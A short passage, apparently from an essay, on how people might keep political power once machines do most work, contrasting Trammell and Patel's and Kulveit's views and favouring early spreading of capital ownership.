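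The recipients would depend on the donors' continued goodwill, or on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some political power because they could still cause serious damage. Kulveit replies that a state that relied mostly on machines would have less to fear from such threats, and might treat a large human population as a danger to control. Spreading ownership of capital while people still have votes and useful work looks safer than relying on threats later.
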